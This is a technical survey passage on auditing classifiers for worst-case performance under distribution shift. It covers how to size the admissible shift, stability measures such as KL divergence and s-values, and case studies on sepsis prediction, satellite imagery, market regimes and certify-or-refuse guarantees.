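Classification error weights every mistake equally, which can direct attention to the wrong group. Suppose all of group B's errors are missed diseases and all of group C's are false alarms. Group C has the higher error rate, 25% compared with 10%. If a missed disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the average loss is 1.0 in group B and 0.25 in group C, so group B is the greater concern.

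An audit of accuracy can focus on the wrong worst case when predictions are used to allocate a scarce resource. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency department with a limited supply of a treatment. One type of patient has unpredictable outcomes but almost never needs intensive treatment. Another type is easier to predict, but some of these patients need treatment far more than others. An audit of accuracy puts more weight on the first type because the predictions are worse, but the department can treat these patients in almost any order without much harm. Its decisions are more likely to get worse when the second type becomes common, because even a modest error can send the treatment to the wrong patient.

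Ren and colleagues tested this with US census data. In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and a decision-maker used the predictions to give a limited number of people help meant for those on low incomes. The researchers measured the decision loss, meaning how far these choices fell short of the best choices possible with perfect information. They then searched for the shift that reduced accuracy most and the shift that increased decision loss most. On average, the first shift caused only 14% of the decision loss that the second caused, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have greatly underestimated the possible harm.

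These losses do not fit the methods described so far, because whether an error matters depends on who else needs the resource. A falsely high score does no harm if there is enough for everyone. Ren and colleagues therefore let the mix of people change within each state and let some states become more common than others. This also allows for related arrivals, such as a surge of patients with respiratory illness. The search is approximate, so its worst-case estimates can be too low. In a check on groups of eight people, 87% of the results exceeded 80% of the value found by a standard solver, and all exceeded 60%.

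An auditor can repeat an audit with several losses to see whether the conclusions change. Deciding which harms to count, and how heavily, requires knowledge of how people will use the predictions.

### A family that contains the deployment distribution

Even if every other assumption holds, a certificate guarantees nothing about a distribution outside its family. At α = 20%, for example, group D can make up at most 25% of deployment cases. If 70% of cases come from group D and 30% from group A, the error rate is 29.5%, above the worst-case figure of 25%. The auditor could detect this problem from unlabelled data if they record each case's group. But even if D's share were below 25%, an outcome shift could still put the distribution outside the family. The choice of α or radius is therefore partly a judgement about changes the auditor cannot observe.

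Some auditors use unlabelled inputs to estimate the deployment distribution, so the family contains only one distribution. This estimate can be wrong without any visible sign. Lou and Luo tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, by making images that were difficult for a classifier more common. This is a pure covariate shift, which the method is meant to handle. They estimated the weights with a second model trained to distinguish source inputs from deployment inputs. When this model received the classifier's class probabilities and summary measures of its uncertainty, the method exceeded its risk limit in 6.5% of trials, close to the intended 5%. When the model received only the class probabilities, the failure rate rose to 28.0%. The poor weights were too close to equal, so the effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the actual size and did not reveal the error.

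The family can also depend on facts that cannot be determined from the source data. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this problem in linear regression in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. Suppose an input X has variance 1 in the source, and the best-fitting line for predicting an outcome Y has slope b. Some of this relationship may come from an unrecorded cause of both X and Y. If the effect of X on Y is b, an independent shift in X adds nothing to the line's average squared error. If the effect is b − 1, an independent shift with an average square of m adds m to the error. Data from a single environment fit both explanations equally well. Data from a second environment, where X has a different average, would distinguish them.

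Kostin and colleagues therefore calculate the worst-case risk under every explanation that fits the source data and take the highest:

sup over explanations θ that fit the data, sup over Q in 𝒰(θ), of R(Q).

In the example, if the effect of X could be anything from b − 1 to b + 1, the auditor would add m to the source error. The researchers prove that, in their linear setting, existing methods for training robust models do not minimize this risk when several explanations fit the data. In tests on gene-expression data, those methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from environments absent from training.

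## How large a shift should the audit allow?

The size of the admissible family often decides whether a classifier passes an audit. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of up to 20%. If only the mix of the four groups can change, the classifier passes at α = 50%, where its worst-case error is 15%, and fails at α = 20%, where it is 25%.

Data from a single domain, such as one hospital, country or year, cannot determine how large a shift the audit should allow. Two hospitals could audit the same classifier on the same 10,000 cases from the source, even though one treats similar patients to the source and the other is on a different continent. They need to allow for shifts of different sizes, but the cases only show how patients vary within the source, not how much patients elsewhere differ from them. An auditor has to use other information to choose the size, or instead find the smallest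 shift that would make the classifier unacceptable.

### Setting the size by policy

An auditor can decide which groups deserve protection and set α to the share of the smallest one. In the running example, the smallest is group D, with 5% of cases, so α is 5% and the worst-case error is 40%. The family then includes deployments made up entirely of one named group or of any mix of them. It also includes any unnamed group that makes up at least 5% of the source and that the core attributes distinguish.

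This choice is based on fairness rather than a forecast. The classifier fails the audit because it performs badly on patients in group D, even though the hospital may never see a population made up only of them. The policy also leaves out some possible deployments. At α = 5%, nothing can become more than 20 times as common as in the source, so an epidemic that raised a disease from 1% of patients to 30% would fall outside the family.

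Protecting smaller groups also requires more data, and the policy is hard to apply to distance-based families. A family needs a Hellinger radius of 0.88 to include a deployment with only group D, and at that radius the bound for this classifier is already 100%.

### Limits on familiar quantities

Experts who have no opinion about α may know how much a particular quantity could change. If they are confident that no kind of patient will become more than twice as common, α is 50%. They may also think a new hospital could order up to 20 percentage points fewer tests. In the laboratory example of Thams and colleagues, a uniform shift of that size lowers testing from 27% to 11% among healthy patients and from 73% to 49% among sick ones. A doctor can compare those rates with records from other hospitals.

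A single limit on many quantities is harder to interpret. In their test on generated faces, Thams and colleagues let 31 log-odds parameters shift and limited the overall size of the shift to 2. Within that limit, one attribute could go from 50% of people to 88% if nothing else changed, or all 31 parameters could move by 0.36 each, which would raise a share of 50% to 59%. Few experts could say whether 2 is a reasonable limit for both cases. The quadratic search also works with limits that let some parameters move further than others, so an auditor can allow larger shifts in the quantities that vary most in practice.

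### Differences among past domains

If the auditor has data from several domains, the differences among them indicate how much the next one might differ. Suppose 19 hospitals have used the classifier and a 20th is about to start. If the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, each has the same chance of having the highest error rate. The probability that the new hospital has a higher error rate than all 19 others is therefore 5%, or less if ties are possible. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies the same argument about ranks to individual cases.

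The argument also gives a radius, which is the largest distance from the source to any of the 19 hospitals. If the source is not one of the 19, the new hospital lies within that radius with at least 95% probability. For example, if the largest Hellinger distance between group mixes is 0.2, the worst-case error is 17%, provided that error rates within groups stay fixed. When the auditor has labels from all 19 hospitals, no radius is necessary, because the highest of their error rates is a 95% limit for the new hospital. This limit can also reflect outcome shifts.

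The 5% applies to one new hospital. If ten start using the classifier, the probability that the worst of all 29 is a new one is 10/29, or 34%. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of past hospitals, and an auditor's 19 might happen to be easy ones. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of all hospitals fall below the highest past error rate, the auditor needs 59 past hospitals, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

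Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and it fails whenever there is reason to expect the next domain to be different:

- There is a trend. If error rates have risen every year for 19 years, the 20th year will probably be the worst.
- The new domain is of a different type, such as a private clinic after 19 public hospitals.
- The developers used the past domains to train or choose the classifier.

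The domains do not have to be independent. A change in national guidelines could affect all 20 hospitals without breaking the assumption, as long as it doesn't single out the new one.

### Bounds for a new network of clients

*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, develops this idea for networks of clients that keep their data private. Each client has its own distribution of cases, which the researchers treat as a random draw from a "meta-distribution", a distribution of distributions. A server sends the classifier to each client, which returns only the classifier's average loss.

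When new clients come from the same meta-distribution as the observed ones, the paper gives a confidence bound on the share of clients with an error rate above any chosen level. With 500 clients, 1,000 cases each and 95% confidence, the margins are 6.8 points for the error rates and 10 points for the share of clients. If 4% of the observed clients have error rates of at least 23.2%, the bound is that at most 14% of all clients have true error rates of 30% or more. With only 19 clients, the margin for the share would be 42 points.

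For a network with a different meta-distribution, the server searches for the worst meta-distribution within a distance ε of the original. If only the mix of client types can change, the server reweights the observed losses, as in the four-group example, with clients in place of groups. To cover new types of client, the researchers use a Wasserstein distance. Each client calculates its worst-case loss at several radii, and the server finds the most harmful way to divide a total budget among the clients. Both methods also give confidence bounds, although the theorems leave some constants unspecified.

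The method does not determine ε. The researchers assume it is known and state that certification would be impossible without such a limit. They give the example of a developer who can test an app on users in Hong Kong but hopes to release it in New York. To use the bound, the developer must know how far apart the two populations could be.

The experiments used 1,000 simulated clients with 1,000 images each, drawn from four public image datasets. The researchers created all the differences between clients by applying a random linear distortion to each client's images, giving each client a random mix of classes, or both. To test the bound without a shift, they randomly split the clients into observed and unseen groups, which makes the groups exchangeable by design. The main text reports 500 clients in each group, but the appendix reports 100 observed and 400 unseen. With 100 observed clients,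 the margin for the share of clients would be 20 points, compared with 10 points for 500.

The researchers simulated a new network by changing the mix of image types in CIFAR-10. Clients in the source network had mostly high-resolution images, and those in the new network had mostly low-resolution ones. A second test moved from colourful images to greyer ones. The bounds held in the published plots and were close to the new network's actual results. This supports the mathematics when ε is suitable, but the researchers plotted bounds for several values of ε and did not test a way to choose it in advance.

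### Variation within one dataset

Many auditors have only one dataset. Cauchois and colleagues propose using the variation inside it as a guide, on the grounds that future data could well shift as much as the existing data already vary. They work with sets of possible labels instead of single predictions, and the error is the failure to include the correct label. They estimate the radius as follows:

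1. Choose a minimum subset size, δ, and draw many random directions in the space of inputs.
2. For each direction, look at every slice of the data between two parallel boundaries that contains at least a share δ of the cases. Find the slice where the sets miss the correct label most often.
3. Enlarge the sets until even the worst slice has the required coverage, such as 95%, in most directions.
4. Find the radius at which a worst-case bound would require sets of the same size.

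The last step uses an f-divergence, such as the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (q/p − 1)² under P. If the error rate on the source is e, the highest error rate within a chi-squared radius ρ is

e + √(ρe(1 − e)),

as long as this does not exceed 1. For example, sets that miss 3.2% of labels on the source will miss at most 5% within a radius of 0.01.

In the running example, the worst 20% mix of groups has an error rate of 25%, which the formula also gives at a radius of 0.25. Including every 20% subpopulation would require a radius of 4, where the bound is 70%. The auditor therefore chooses the smaller radius, which allows for the error rate seen in the worst mix but is too small to include the mix itself. The 25% bound also covers other kinds of shift, such as changes in outcomes, if they stay within that radius.

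Cauchois and colleagues tried the method on new test sets that other researchers had built by repeating the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Standard prediction sets covered the correct label 88% of the time on the new CIFAR-10 data, against a target of 95%, and 80% of the time on the new ImageNet data, against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage on both and were not much larger. In another experiment on nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01, roughly the median size of the shifts they had created, so that experiment tests the bound but not the method for estimating its radius.

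The researchers call their estimate of plausible shift heuristic. The auditor still has to choose δ, so the radius again depends on a choice of subpopulation size. Variation within one hospital may also be a poor guide to variation between hospitals, which may use different scanners.

### The smallest shift that makes a classifier unacceptable

The robustness threshold, α*, avoids choosing a family in advance by starting from an acceptable error rate. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, do the same with a distance. They argue that analysts can more easily say how much error or financial loss they can tolerate than how large a divergence they expect. Their measure of stability is the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at which the average loss reaches a threshold y:

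I(y) = minimum over Q of KL(Q‖P), subject to E[R] ≥ y under Q.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(q/p) under Q, and R is the loss or, if only certain attributes can change, the conditional risk. A higher value of I means a more stable classifier. A dual formula reduces the search to a single number:

I(y) = maximum over λ of {λy − ln E[exp(λR)]}, with the expectation under P.

The nearest harmful distribution gives each case a weight proportional to exp(λR), so it favours the riskiest cases without removing the others entirely. For the four groups and a threshold of 20%, λ is about 6.7 and the stability is 0.39. Other mixes also reach 20% error at slightly greater distances:

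| Mix | A | B | C | D | Error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Nearest mix with 20% error | 32% | 19% | 21% | 28% | 20% | 0.39 |
| Equal groups | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.41 |
| Only D grows, others shrink in proportion | 40% | 17% | 7% | 37% | 20% | 0.47 |

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) puts a similar measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is exp(−KL) for the smallest shift that would change the sign of a statistical result, such as a positive treatment effect, so values near 1 indicate instability. To apply this to a classifier, an auditor can use its risk minus the acceptable level, which changes sign when the error rate crosses the threshold. In the example, the s-value is exp(−0.39), or 0.68. Keeping only a share α of the source population, chosen by any attribute, gives exp(−KL) = α, so the smallest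 harmful shift is about as large as discarding 32% of the population.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values above 0.6 as a warning. They base this figure on their own experience, and it is not a tested standard for classifiers. They add that a threshold should generally depend on how much shift the user expects.

The result also depends on which variables may change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculate "directional" s-values, which let the distribution of chosen variables change while the conditional distribution of everything else given those variables stays fixed. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give the same regression slope and the same p-value. In one dataset, the general s-value is 0.465 but the directional value for the input is 0, so no change in the input's distribution alone could reduce the slope to zero. In another, both values are 0.63.

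The 0.68 above is a directional value, which allows only the mix of groups to change. If any part of the distribution can change, the smallest divergence that raises the error rate from 10% to 20% is 0.044, and the s-value is 0.96. These two figures depend only on the error rate and the threshold, so they add no information to a held-out test. Directional values do add information, but like other estimates based on fitted conditional risks, they can make a classifier look safer than it is.

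High thresholds can be hard to assess when the loss has no maximum. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for losses with an exponential tail, the error of any estimation method must fall more slowly as data is added once the threshold exceeds twice the average loss. At four times the average, 100 times as much data reduces the error only about threefold, compared with tenfold when the threshold is below twice the average.

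### Judging whether the shift is plausible

A stability figure does not show whether the shift will happen. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach with research on smoking and lung cancer. Scientists found the causal link credible partly because an unrecorded factor would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain it away, but someone still had to judge what was unrealistic. Similarly, a hospital has to judge whether group D could grow from 5% of its patients to 28%.

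The hospital also cannot dismiss the risk just because the nearest harmful mix looks implausible. At a clinic in a neighbourhood where many people belong to group D, D might grow to 37% while the other groups shrink in proportion. That mix is further from the source but may be more realistic, so the auditor needs to consider harmful shifts beyond the closest one.

Stability figures are easier to use for comparing models, since the auditor can check which one withstands the larger shift. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict whether people used healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply on data from later years. In this problem and a queueing problem, the designs that the stability measure ranked highest kept performing well under a range of shifts.

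A comparison can still depend on what counts as a large shift. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure two changes together: making some cases more common and altering the inputs themselves, as measurement errors might. For a case that moves from input x to x′ and receives weight w, the cost is

θ₁w‖x′ − x‖² + θ₂(w ln w − w + 1),

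where w = 1 means no change in frequency. The label stays the same. Stability is the lowest average cost at which the risk reaches the chosen threshold. If θ₁ is infinite, inputs cannot change and the measure reduces to the KL version. If θ₂ is infinite, only inputs can change.

The auditor has to set θ₁ and θ₂, which determine how much a change in measurement counts relative to a change in frequency. In the running example, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% by reweighting alone counts as a shift of 0.044θ₂. If the classifier could be made to fail on another tenth of cases by moving each one a squared distance of 0.2, that would count as a shift of 0.02θ₁. Which shift is smaller depends on the ratio of the two weights.

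This choice changed the ranking of models in the researchers' tests on income, health insurance and COVID-19 deaths. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered inputs, and tilted training, which emphasises cases with high losses. Adversarial training was more stable when the audit set a low penalty for altering inputs, and tilted training was more stable when it set a low penalty for reweighting cases. Auditors who expect faulty measurements could therefore prefer a different model from those who expect a new mix of patients.

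Blanchet and colleagues also let one input change at a time to find which inputs a model was most sensitive to. With an error threshold of 40%, both of their income models were notably sensitive to the variable recording whether a person was American Indian. They then checked accuracy by racial group, and the neural network's fell from 82% to 72% in the worst-served group.

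## How close do worst-case estimates come to performance observed under real shift?

Researchers sometimes check an audit against data from another hospital, a later year or a different region. This can show whether the observed risk stayed below the audit's worst-case estimate, how far below it was, and whether the audit ranked competing models correctly. An audit can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A bound of 100% error always holds, but it is useless for choosing a model. An audit that overestimates every model's risk by 10 percentage points still ranks the models correctly.

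### What a comparison can show

An error rate below the bound in one deployment is weak evidence that the bound is correct. In the running example, the audit at α = 20% gives a worst-case error of 25%. Suppose a new hospital adopts the classifier and measures an error rate of 13%. That result is consistent with a bound of 25%, but also with bounds of 15% and 60%, so it gives little reason to prefer one of them. Even a faulty bound usually holds in any one deployment, because few deployments come close to the worst case. If one deployment in ten would exceed a faulty bound, an auditor needs 29 independent deployments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. If one in a hundred would, the auditor needs 299.

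The deployment may also lie outside the admissible family. An audit at α = 20% does not cover a hospital with 60% of its patients from group A and 40% from group D, because the share from group D is too large, even though the hospital's error rate would be 19%, which is below 25%. An error rate above 25% would not necessarily refute the audit, because the hospital might be outside the family. To find out, the auditor needs the hospital's group shares and labels.

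The gap between audited and observed risk may come from a loose bound, a deployment shift milder than the worst case, or both, and comparing the two figures can't separate these causes. A simple measure of the gap is the observed rise in error over the held-out figure, as a share of the rise given by the audit. If the held-out error is 10%, the audited error 25% and the observed error 13%, error rose by 3 points out of a possible 15, or 20%. When this share is below half, the held-out figure was closer to the observed error than the audited one was. The audit can still be correct in that case, since it estimates the worst case, but its figure should not be used as a forecast.

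Evaluating how well an audit ranks models requires several models and another ranking method for comparison. If the audit and the held-out test select the same model, the audit has not changed the decision, however well that model later performs. With few candidates, an audit may also select the best model by chance, since a random choice among four models does so a quarter of the time.

### A second hospital

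The sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues included a comparison with another hospital. The researchers trained the model on records from 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A over four years. They audited it on 10,000 held-out patients, allowing only test ordering to change. Hospital B was in the same health network and had a similar patient mix and sepsis rate, but it ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A.

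As α falls, tested patients make up a larger share of the worst-case subpopulation. At α = 39%, that share reaches 23%, the same as at Hospital B. The researchers therefore expected the model's accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the worst-case estimate for α = 39%. The observed accuracy was lower than at Hospital A but roughly equal to the estimate, and well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

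The researchers chose 39% by looking at Hospital B's ordering rate, so the estimate was not a blind forecast. With only Hospital A's data, they would have had no reason to choose 39% over 20% or 60%, and the estimated accuracy depends on that choice. The study therefore shows that the estimate was close once the size of the shift was known. A hospital could use the method in the same way before adopting a model, since it can count its own test orders without knowing which predictions would be right.

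Matching the overall ordering rate also does not guarantee that Hospital B was in the family. At α = 39%, a test order can become at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, times as common among patients with the same demographics and sepsis status. If Hospital B ordered about twice as many tests for every kind of patient, it was within this limit. Even α = 48% would have been small enough, because 11% divided by 23% is 0.48. If it tested some kind of patient three times as often and others at nearly the same rate, it exceeded the limit. The estimate could still be close, but the theory would not explain why.

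A close match was also fairly easy to achieve. Doubling the ordering rate had little effect on accuracy, so the held-out accuracy must also have been close to the observed accuracy. Accuracy is an insensitive measure here because only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis, so a model that missed all of them and raised no false alarms would be 97.9% accurate. Comparing missed cases could have been a harder test and closer to what doctors care about.

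A worst-case estimate is a lower bound on accuracy, so a correct estimate could have been much lower than Hospital B's accuracy. The match could mean that Hospital B's testing policy was close to the most harmful one in the family. It could also mean that the audit understated the worst case, and that Hospital B's policy was milder than the true worst case by about the same amount. Data from one hospital and one model cannot distinguish these explanations.

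### Later satellite images

Li and colleagues tested whether an audit could identify which of several models would perform best on future data. The task was to assign satellite images to 62 categories of land or building use. They trained the models on 76,863 images taken between 2002 and 2013, audited them on separate images from the same period, and then measured their performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

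Three of the four models started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DenseNet ERM used ordinary training, while DenseNet IRM used a method meant to make the same features work across regions and years. DPN-68 had a different architecture. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Its weights were an average of CLIP's original weights and those of a version trained further on the satellite images.

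The researchers allowed subpopulations to depend on location, region, year, cloud cover and the true label. The loss was cross-entropy. The results on held-out and later images were:

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy in Africa | Later loss in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
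| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average held-out loss, and three models tied for the highest held-out accuracy. CLIP WiSE-FT did best in the worst-case audit, by a margin that grew as α fell. On later images, CLIP WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss, both overall and in Africa. Anyone choosing by average held-out loss would have picked DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest overall accuracy on those images, 5 points below CLIP WiSE-FT.

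CLIP WiSE-FT also came out ahead when the researchers used only region, year and label as core attributes. Adding the label greatly raised the audited losses for every model, because some classes were far harder than others. This was relevant to the later data because the mix of classes in Africa had changed as well as the dates, with many more single-unit and multi-unit residential buildings in the later images.

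### A handicap for the winning model

The held-out test looked worse in this comparison than it would have in practice. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average held-out loss of about 1.6, below DenseNet IRM's 2.44, so the held-out test would have selected it too. To see whether the audit would still detect its robustness, Li and colleagues raised its loss to match the worst of the other models by changing its temperature, a number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class comes first. They had also picked the mixture of CLIP weights that gave about the same accuracy as the other models.

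The change of temperature may also have influenced the audit, because it seems to have made the probabilities flatter. CLIP WiSE-FT's accuracy was 23 points lower on African images than on the held-out images, but its loss was only 0.30 higher. Flat probabilities have this effect because the loss for a wrong answer is only a little higher than for a right one. In the extreme case, a model that gives each of the 62 classes the same probability has a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image, so its worst-case loss is also 4.13 at any α. That is lower than the loss of each of the three ImageNet models in Africa, even though its predictions are the same for every image.

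Part of CLIP WiSE-FT's advantage in the audit may therefore reflect cautious probabilities rather than better recognition. Li and colleagues attribute some of DenseNet ERM's poor worst-case result to overconfidence when it was wrong. CLIP WiSE-FT also did better on the later accuracies, which are more convincing because the temperature cannot affect them. An audit of classification error would have avoided the problem.

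Errors in the fitted conditional risks probably did not create CLIP WiSE-FT's advantage. The second model underestimated extreme losses more for the ImageNet models than for CLIP WiSE-FT, so more accurate estimates should have widened the gap. However, the test was not blind, because earlier research had already found that CLIP-based models did well on this dataset when the time and place changed, which was one reason Li and colleagues included one.

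### Did the later losses stay below the audited values?

For the four main models, Li and colleagues plotted the audited values as curves. They gave exact figures for two further pairs of models, each consisting of a CLIP mixture and an ImageNet model with similar held-out accuracy. At α = 10%, all four later losses were below the audited ones:

| Model | Held-out loss | Audited worst-case loss | Later loss | Share of the audited rise that occurred |
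|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 2% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 | 24% |
| CLIP WiSE-27 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 2% |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 | 21% |

All four models were tested on the same later images, so these are not four independent successes. If the images were easy for one model, they were probably easy for the others. The audited losses were also far from the later losses. The held-out loss was closer for every model, and the loss of the two CLIP mixtures hardly changed on the later images. However, the later figures are averages over all regions, while the audited ones describe the worst tenth of the source data. Comparing the audited losses with the later loss in Africa would have been a harder test, but the study reports African results only for the main four models.

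The later images were outside the admissible family whenever the year was a core attribute. No source image was taken after 2013, so reweighting the source cannot produce a population from 2016 to 2018. The audited figure could still be a useful guide if pictures from 2017 resemble those from 2012, but the definition of worst-case risk does not cover the later images.

The audited losses ranked the four models in the same order as the later losses, while held-out loss could not distinguish between the models within either pair. A random ordering of four models would be right only one time in 24, but the two CLIP mixtures are closely related, so the result is mainly further evidence that CLIP-based models did better than ImageNet ones on this dataset.

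The order was different for accuracy. VGG-11 had the highest audited loss of the four models, but it classified 45% of later images correctly, compared with 40% for ResNet-18. An auditor who used worst-case loss to choose the more accurate of the two would have picked the wrong one. Held-out accuracy, which was 51% for VGG-11 and 48% for ResNet-18, ranked them correctly.

### Calm markets and crises

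A study of stock markets shows how much a comparison can depend on facts that become available only afterwards. In Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, the source is a mixture of calm and crisis days, and deployment may have a different mixture. If π is the share of crisis days in training and π′ the share in deployment, the change in risk is

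(π′ − π) × (risk on crisis days − risk on calm days).

This holds exactly if the risk within each kind of day stays fixed, as in the four-group example. An auditor who does not know the second factor can replace it with a limit based on how easily a classifier can tell crisis days from calm ones. The resulting penalty is

|π′ − π| × (2a − 1),

where a is that classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of day. It is an upper limit on the rise in risk if some model could predict perfectly on both kinds of day. Otherwise the bound needs another term.

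Poudel used 25 years of daily prices for ten share indices. Five types of model learned from eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, and the following two years served as deployment. This gave 84 periods across the ten indices. Poudel then calculated the rank correlation between the penalty and the size of the change in risk, where 1 means that the two always put periods in the same order and 0 means no relationship:

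| Data | Crisis share used in the penalty | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The actual future share | 0.72 |
| Real markets | The actual future share | 0.73 |
| Real markets | An estimate from training data alone | 0.08 |

The difference between simulated and real data does not explain the sharp fall in the table. When Poudel supplied the actual share of crisis days, the penalty tracked the change in risk about equally well in both. It failed to track the change when the calculation used only information available before deployment, and the 95% interval for that correlation included zero.

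Even the 0.73 is weaker evidence than it looks. Poudel measured the risks on calm and crisis days within the deployment period and combined them using the two crisis shares, rather than comparing the penalty with the full difference between training and deployment performance. Both the penalty and the measured change therefore contain the factor |π′ − π|. The other factor in the penalty hardly varied, at 0.93 with a spread of 0.02, so the penalty was close to a fixed multiple of |π′ − π|. Two quantities that share a factor tend to rise and fall together even if the rest of the theory adds nothing. The comparison also leaves out any change in risk within calm or crisis days, which would be an outcome shift.

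The interval around 0.73, which runs from 0.64 to 0.80, is probably too narrow. It assumes that the 84 periods are independent, but a worldwide crisis affects many indices in the same two years.

The correlation also doesn't measure how loose the penalty is. Suppose the share of crisis days rises from 20% to 50%, and a model is wrong on 48% of calm days and 52% of crisis days. Its error rate rises by 30% of 4 points, or 1.2 points. The penalty is 30% of 0.93, or 28 points, which is more than 20 times too large. Penalties this loose could still correlate highly with the true changes. The penalty also depends on the mix of days and not on the model, so it is the same for all five models in a period and cannot be used to rank them.

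The estimate from training data failed partly because Poudel used the probability that a calm day is followed by a crisis day, which is the right quantity for tomorrow's risk but not for the next two years. If that probability is 1%, and a crisis day is followed by a calm one 3% of the time, then crisis days make up 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of all days in the long run. This long-run share would be a more sensible input, but it would usually be close to the share of crisis days in the training data, so the estimate would predict almost no change. Past prices would still give little warning of an unusually bad two years.

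Poudel concludes that the method is useful for explaining failures afterwards and for testing hypothetical crises, but not for forecasting. An auditor can still test what would happen if half of all days were crisis days. But the auditor must choose how large a shift to allow, and the market data could not determine that in advance.

### Certificates that refuse

Some recent methods use unlabelled deployment data to check whether they can guarantee a required standard, and return a refusal if they can't. They estimate the shift rather than search for the worst one, but tests on real data raise similar problems.

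Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. The system had to answer at least 60% of the news questions automatically, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. The researchers fixed this target before examining any data and used the evaluation labels only once, so their protocol was much closer to a blind test than those of the sepsis or satellite studies.

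The procedure issued no guarantee in any of 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A later check with labels supports this result. Within the 10% error limit, the models could have answered an estimated 5% and 21% of the questions, far short of the 60% a guarantee required. A simpler rule that ignored sampling error issued a guarantee in 99.9% of runs with Llama-3-8B. All of those guarantees were wrong, with about 28% of the answers incorrect.

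The 2,000 refusals amount to two test cases, because the runs for each model reused the same collection of questions. A procedure that always refuses would have had the same record, and Liu, Qiao and colleagues describe the news test as a check on feasibility, not as evidence that the guarantees are valid. In their simulations, the procedure issued guarantees in 8 of 1,024 settings, while a version that knew the exact shift did so in 583. A refusal from the practical version is therefore only weak evidence that the target cannot be met. Neither version gave a false guarantee, and a baseline built on worst-case optimisation issued no guarantees.

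### Forest cover in different areas

*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on a different quantity, the change in risk if developers replaced a model with a version adapted to the deployment data. The adapted version goes into use only if this bound is below zero. One of the tests used map data to distinguish two types of forest cover, with models from one area applied in two others.

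In the planned experiments, adapting the model without a check raised the error rate by up to 2.75 percentage points on average. In a test the researchers designed after seeing the first results, the rise reached 5.66 points. The certificate blocked all of these harmful updates, but also every useful one. In the planned geographic tests, between 40% and 80% of the random data splits contained an update that would have reduced the error rate, though by less than a point on average.

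None of the valid bounds was below the true change in 27,825 calculations on the forest data. Many of these involved the same splits and similar models, so they are far from independent. More informative is a breakdown of one set of bounds, averaged over 50 repetitions of the additional test:

| Part of the change in error rate | True value | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the source data | +1.50 points | +3.83 points |
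| Effect of different inputs | −1.70 points | +1.44 points |
| Effect of different labels for the same inputs | +1.95 points | +3.01 points |
| Total | +1.76 points | +8.28 points |

The total bound was 6.5 points too high. Almost half of the excess came from the bound on the effect of different inputs, which actually reduced the error rate. Another 2.3 points came from the margin for sampling error on the source data, where there was no shift. Outcome shift contributed only 1.1 points, but limiting it that closely required 10,000 labelled deployment cases.

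With that many labels, an auditor can compare the old and new models directly on the deployment data. When Ariq and colleagues did this in one of the new areas, they accepted an update in 80% of the repetitions of one planned experiment and 40% of those of another, and they accepted no harmful updates. The certificate was valid, but once the labels had been collected, it was less useful than this simple comparison.

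### Planned and unplanned shifts

Large collections of real data do not necessarily contain real shifts. *ShiftBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests nine methods on 38 real datasets. For each cohort of cases, a method either guarantees a minimum positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct) or gives no guarantee. *ShiftBench* reports no false guarantees in 19,600 trials where the true value was exactly at the minimum. These trials are the hardest test of whether a method avoids false guarantees, but they have to be constructed, because in an ordinary deployment the true value is unknown and rarely falls exactly at the minimum.

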